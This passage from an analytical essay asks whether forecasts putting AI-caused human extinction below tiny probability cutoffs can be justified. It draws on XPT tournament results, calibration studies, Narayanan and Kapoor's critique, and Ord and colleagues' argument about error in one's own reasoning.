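The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who made more accurate short-range forecasts held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor worried experts can claim that the better short-range forecasters agree with them.

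Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always answers "no" to extinction will have a perfect record until extinction happens.

### Forecasts that assume AGI

One of the XPT's unresolved questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, it will be another AI milestone that the superforecasters thought very unlikely.

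The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a LEAP survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2047.

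Doubt that AGI will arrive therefore does little to support a very low estimate. Someone who accepts the 80% and puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 in 10,000 must think that AGI, if it arrives, has less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing extinction by then. For an estimate below 1 in a million, that chance must be less than 1 in 800,000.

The superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey were much less confident than that. Their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. It was also 1% when they instead assumed transformative AI, which the survey defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The experts gave 3% on that assumption, half their figure for AGI.

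Differences in question wording may explain part of these increases. As Hadshar notes, the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question was about human extinction, with no further details. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, so some of them may have included nuclear war and other dangers in their answers.

### Why nobody can test a forecast of 1 in a million

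If a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in a million to each of *n* unrelated events and none of them happens, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that their average probability is below about 3/*n*. Supporting an average below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 events, and supporting one below 1 in a million would take about 3 million. Even if all 38 of the XPT's answered questions had been about events of this kind, they would only have supported an average below about 8%.

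Superforecasters earned their reputation on very different questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the American intelligence community's forecasting tournaments used questions that experts had judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes". They expect methods for improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit runs out. Philip Tetlock led much of the original research on superforecasters and helped to organise the XPT, so he has no obvious reason to play down their abilities. According to Tetlock and his colleagues, their critics think that methods for improving forecasts are bound to fail for very rare events, and that it could take centuries to find out who judges such events well. They reply that choosing which dangers to prepare for depends on these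 judgements anyway, so it is worth trying to improve them.

Superforecasters have an impressive record with probabilities in the usual range. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a paper for the company Good Judgment, compared forecasts on 108 questions about elections, economics, COVID-19 and other subjects. Superforecasters' probabilities differed from how often the events happened by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for ordinary users of the company's public site. An error of 1.4 points is very good for an election forecast, but it is 140 times Buffon's cutoff. The superforecasters' error may be smaller for probabilities near zero, but we can't tell from the average whether it is small enough. Ordinary users' forecasts near zero averaged 0.4%, but 6.5% of those events happened.

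Forecasters also often claim complete certainty. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues examined 101,565 forecasts on 73 yes-or-no questions and found that 8.9% were exactly 0 or 1. Superforecasters gave these answers slightly more often than others, though they seem to have kept to them for a whole question only when they were very sure. Across all groups, people who gave only zeros or ones on a question had an average error score of 0.33. If a wrong answer scores 2 and a right one scores 0, as is usual in these tournaments, they were wrong about one time in six. An answer of zero can therefore reflect ordinary confidence rather than a belief that the event is nearly impossible.

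Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G answers 1% even when the true probability is 1 in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and by at most one percentage point.

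Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts F and G would each have to make for F to be 95% likely to get the better score. They get about 100 million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The first number grows with the fourth power of 1 divided by G's lowest forecast, and the second grows with the sixth power. If G never went below 1 in 10,000, the numbers would be about 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴.

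In the thought experiment, F and G forecast different events, which adds a lot of noise. If they forecast the same events, then by a rough calculation about 100,000 events would be enough for the logarithmic score with a 1% floor, and about a billion with a floor of 1 in 10,000. Even 100,000 is hundreds of times more than the XPT's 172 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can exaggerate rare dangers without anyone finding out. For the same reason, even a forecaster whose tiny probabilities are exactly right can't use a track record to prove it.

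It is easier to catch a forecaster whose numbers are too low. If someone gives a probability of 1 in a million to events that really have a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 3,000 will happen. A sceptic could therefore offer indirect evidence by making thousands of such low forecasts about short-range events, if none of the events then happened. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones. Success with rare weather or election results wouldn't show that the same person can judge the chance of extinction from AI.

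### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A sceptic might not need a track record if the argument for a low number is good enough. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the number from such an argument isn't the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one also has to consider the chance that the argument contains a mistake:

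P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the reasoning is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the reasoning is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't.

Suppose a sceptic's reasoning implies that AI extinction has a 1 in a billion chance. The sceptic is 99% confident in the reasoning and would put the risk at 1% if it turned out to be wrong. The overall probability is then

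0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, which equals Buffon's cutoff. The original 1 in a billion contributes almost nothing. It could be 1 in a trillion or exactly zero and the answer would still be about 1 in 10,000.

The next table keeps the figure of 1 in a billion but varies the level of confidence and the fallback number, which is the risk if the reasoning is wrong. The results are approximate.

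| Confidence in the reasoning | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

Ord and colleagues use several kinds of evidence to show that 99.9% confidence is already optimistic for many arguments. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though the calculation is simple and a patient's life may depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving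 one form of lithium.

Physicists made a similar mistake in 1999, when they assessed whether a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below 1 in 500 million a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't.

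For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would destroy the Earth. That is far below Monton's cutoff. But if there were a one in a trillion chance that this estimate was mistaken, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in that case, the overall probability would be about twice Monton's cutoff.

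The formula applies most clearly to calculations like these, which don't allow for errors in their own assumptions. A forecaster such as Thorstad may already have allowed for mistakes when choosing his numbers, and adding the same doubt again would count it twice. But anyone who estimates 1 in 5 million after allowing for mistakes has to think that all possible mistakes together add less than 1 in 5 million to the risk. With a fallback of 1%, the chance of a serious mistake would have to be below 1 in 50,000.

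A sceptic can reduce that chance with several independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using three such arguments: that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Three independent arguments that AI won't cause human extinction, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, would all be wrong only 1 time in 1,000. If the risk of extinction were 1% in that case, the overall risk would be about 1 in 100,000. However, the usual arguments about AI aren't fully independent. If AI became far more capable than a sceptic expected, people might find it harder to defend themselves and to correct early faults, and remote communities might be less safe. A 5% chance that a single mistake like this undermines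 all three arguments would raise the overall risk to at least 1 in 2,000.

### Disputes over the fallback number

These results depend on the fallback number, and a sceptic doesn't have to accept 1%. Finding a mistake in an argument for safety doesn't show much danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument, their new limit on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original. If the sceptic's fallback is 1 in a million, 99% confidence in the reasoning gives an overall risk of about 1 in 90 million.

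Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the fallback should be for the Large Hadron Collider, but think that anyone who chooses a very low one should justify it. They also consider the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher.

The same reasoning would make many other feared events hard to dismiss. Suppose someone is 99% confident in their reasons for thinking that aliens won't invade this century, and would put the chance at 1% if those reasons were wrong. The probability of an invasion is then also about 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues discuss an even more far-fetched case, the worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out.

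That is a good reason to go on dropping pencils, but it shows that the probability of disaster is below a cutoff only if the fallback itself is extremely low. A tiny fallback is easy to defend for pencils, since nobody can describe how dropping one would cause a disaster. It is harder to defend for AI, because companies are trying to build much more powerful systems, forecasters have described ways those systems might kill people, and many researchers put the probability of disaster at several per cent. A sceptic can still reply that the descriptions are speculative and that the researchers are guessing.

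*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair reply if one accepts those probabilities, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the real figure is 1 in 5 million.

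The formula doesn't rule out all very low estimates. Ord and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't predict probabilities below 1 in a million. They also suggest testing a model of a catastrophe by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. Astronomers can do this because small asteroids hit the Earth often and they know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. AI has caused small accidents, but nobody has a similar theory that links their frequency to the probability of extinction.

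### Giving weight to other people's estimates

A sceptic could also choose the fallback by looking at what other informed people think. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 3% for AI extinction by 2100. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a third of one per cent chance that 3% is the right number, and otherwise puts the risk at zero. The average is

0.0033 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0001,

which again equals Buffon's cutoff. The sceptic would have to be about 99.7% sure that the experts' number is wrong for the risk to fall below it.

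The table shows how much weight a sceptic would have to give another group's median to reach each of three cutoffs, if the rest of the weight goes to a probability of zero.

| Whose estimate | Median | Buffon | Condorcet | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried experts, 2023 study | 20% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 30,000 |
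| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 38 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Sceptics, 2023 study | 0.12% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,200 |
| XPT superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 880 |

The two groups from the 2023 study estimated existential catastrophe, not extinction alone.

One objection to giving the worried experts much weight is that people who fear AI are more likely to choose to work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that high estimates can become a sign of commitment among people in AI safety, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups concerned about existential risk. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more willing to learn about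 it.

Only a very strong selection effect would remove the problem. Even if selection made the experts' median ten times too high, the corrected figure would be 0.3%, and a sceptic who gave that figure a weight of 1 in 30 would still reach Buffon's cutoff.

The sceptic could instead favour the forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers, since they gave lower estimates. But giving their 0.088% estimate a weight of 1 in 9 is also enough to reach Buffon's cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that predicting other people's answers is a good test. It rewards accuracy only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort helps when there is so little evidence about AI extinction, and future participants could copy the XPT medians now that they are public.

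A more technical objection is that means can mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, as Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. With a weighted geometric mean, a person who starts at 1 in a billion reaches Buffon's cutoff only by giving the experts' 3% about 67% of the weight, instead of a third of one per cent.

Whether to use the ordinary weighted mean or the geometric mean depends on what the weight means. If it is the probability that the experts' number is the right one to use, the ordinary mean follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if both numbers are imperfect measurements of the same quantity and the truth probably lies between them. Ord and colleagues' argument is about the chance that the sceptic's reasoning is wrong, so the ordinary mean is the appropriate one.

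### If nobody can justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI to do the same. They also think there is no reliable theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they note that a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave answers at least 100 times lower.

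Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people and companies can do has to explain why, and they think a forecaster's guess isn't a good enough reason. They think the people who want restrictions have to justify their estimates, so they don't discuss the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk.

But if no suitable past event, theory or track record supports an estimate of 3%, none supports 1 in a million either. Placing the burden of proof on supporters of restrictions may be a good rule for passing laws, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. A commenter on the essay similarly asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable.

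They do sometimes lean towards the lower numbers. They say any weight given to the XPT forecasts should go to those of the forecasting experts, because past research found these experts more accurate than specialists. The results from the 38 XPT questions, published after the essay, showed no such advantage. They also say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. Taken literally, this would make about 0.015% an optimistic estimate, which is still about 1.5 times Buffon's cutoff.

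Someone who fully accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has no probability to compare with a cutoff, so Nicolausian discounting gives that person no reason to ignore AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader who commented on the essay agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.
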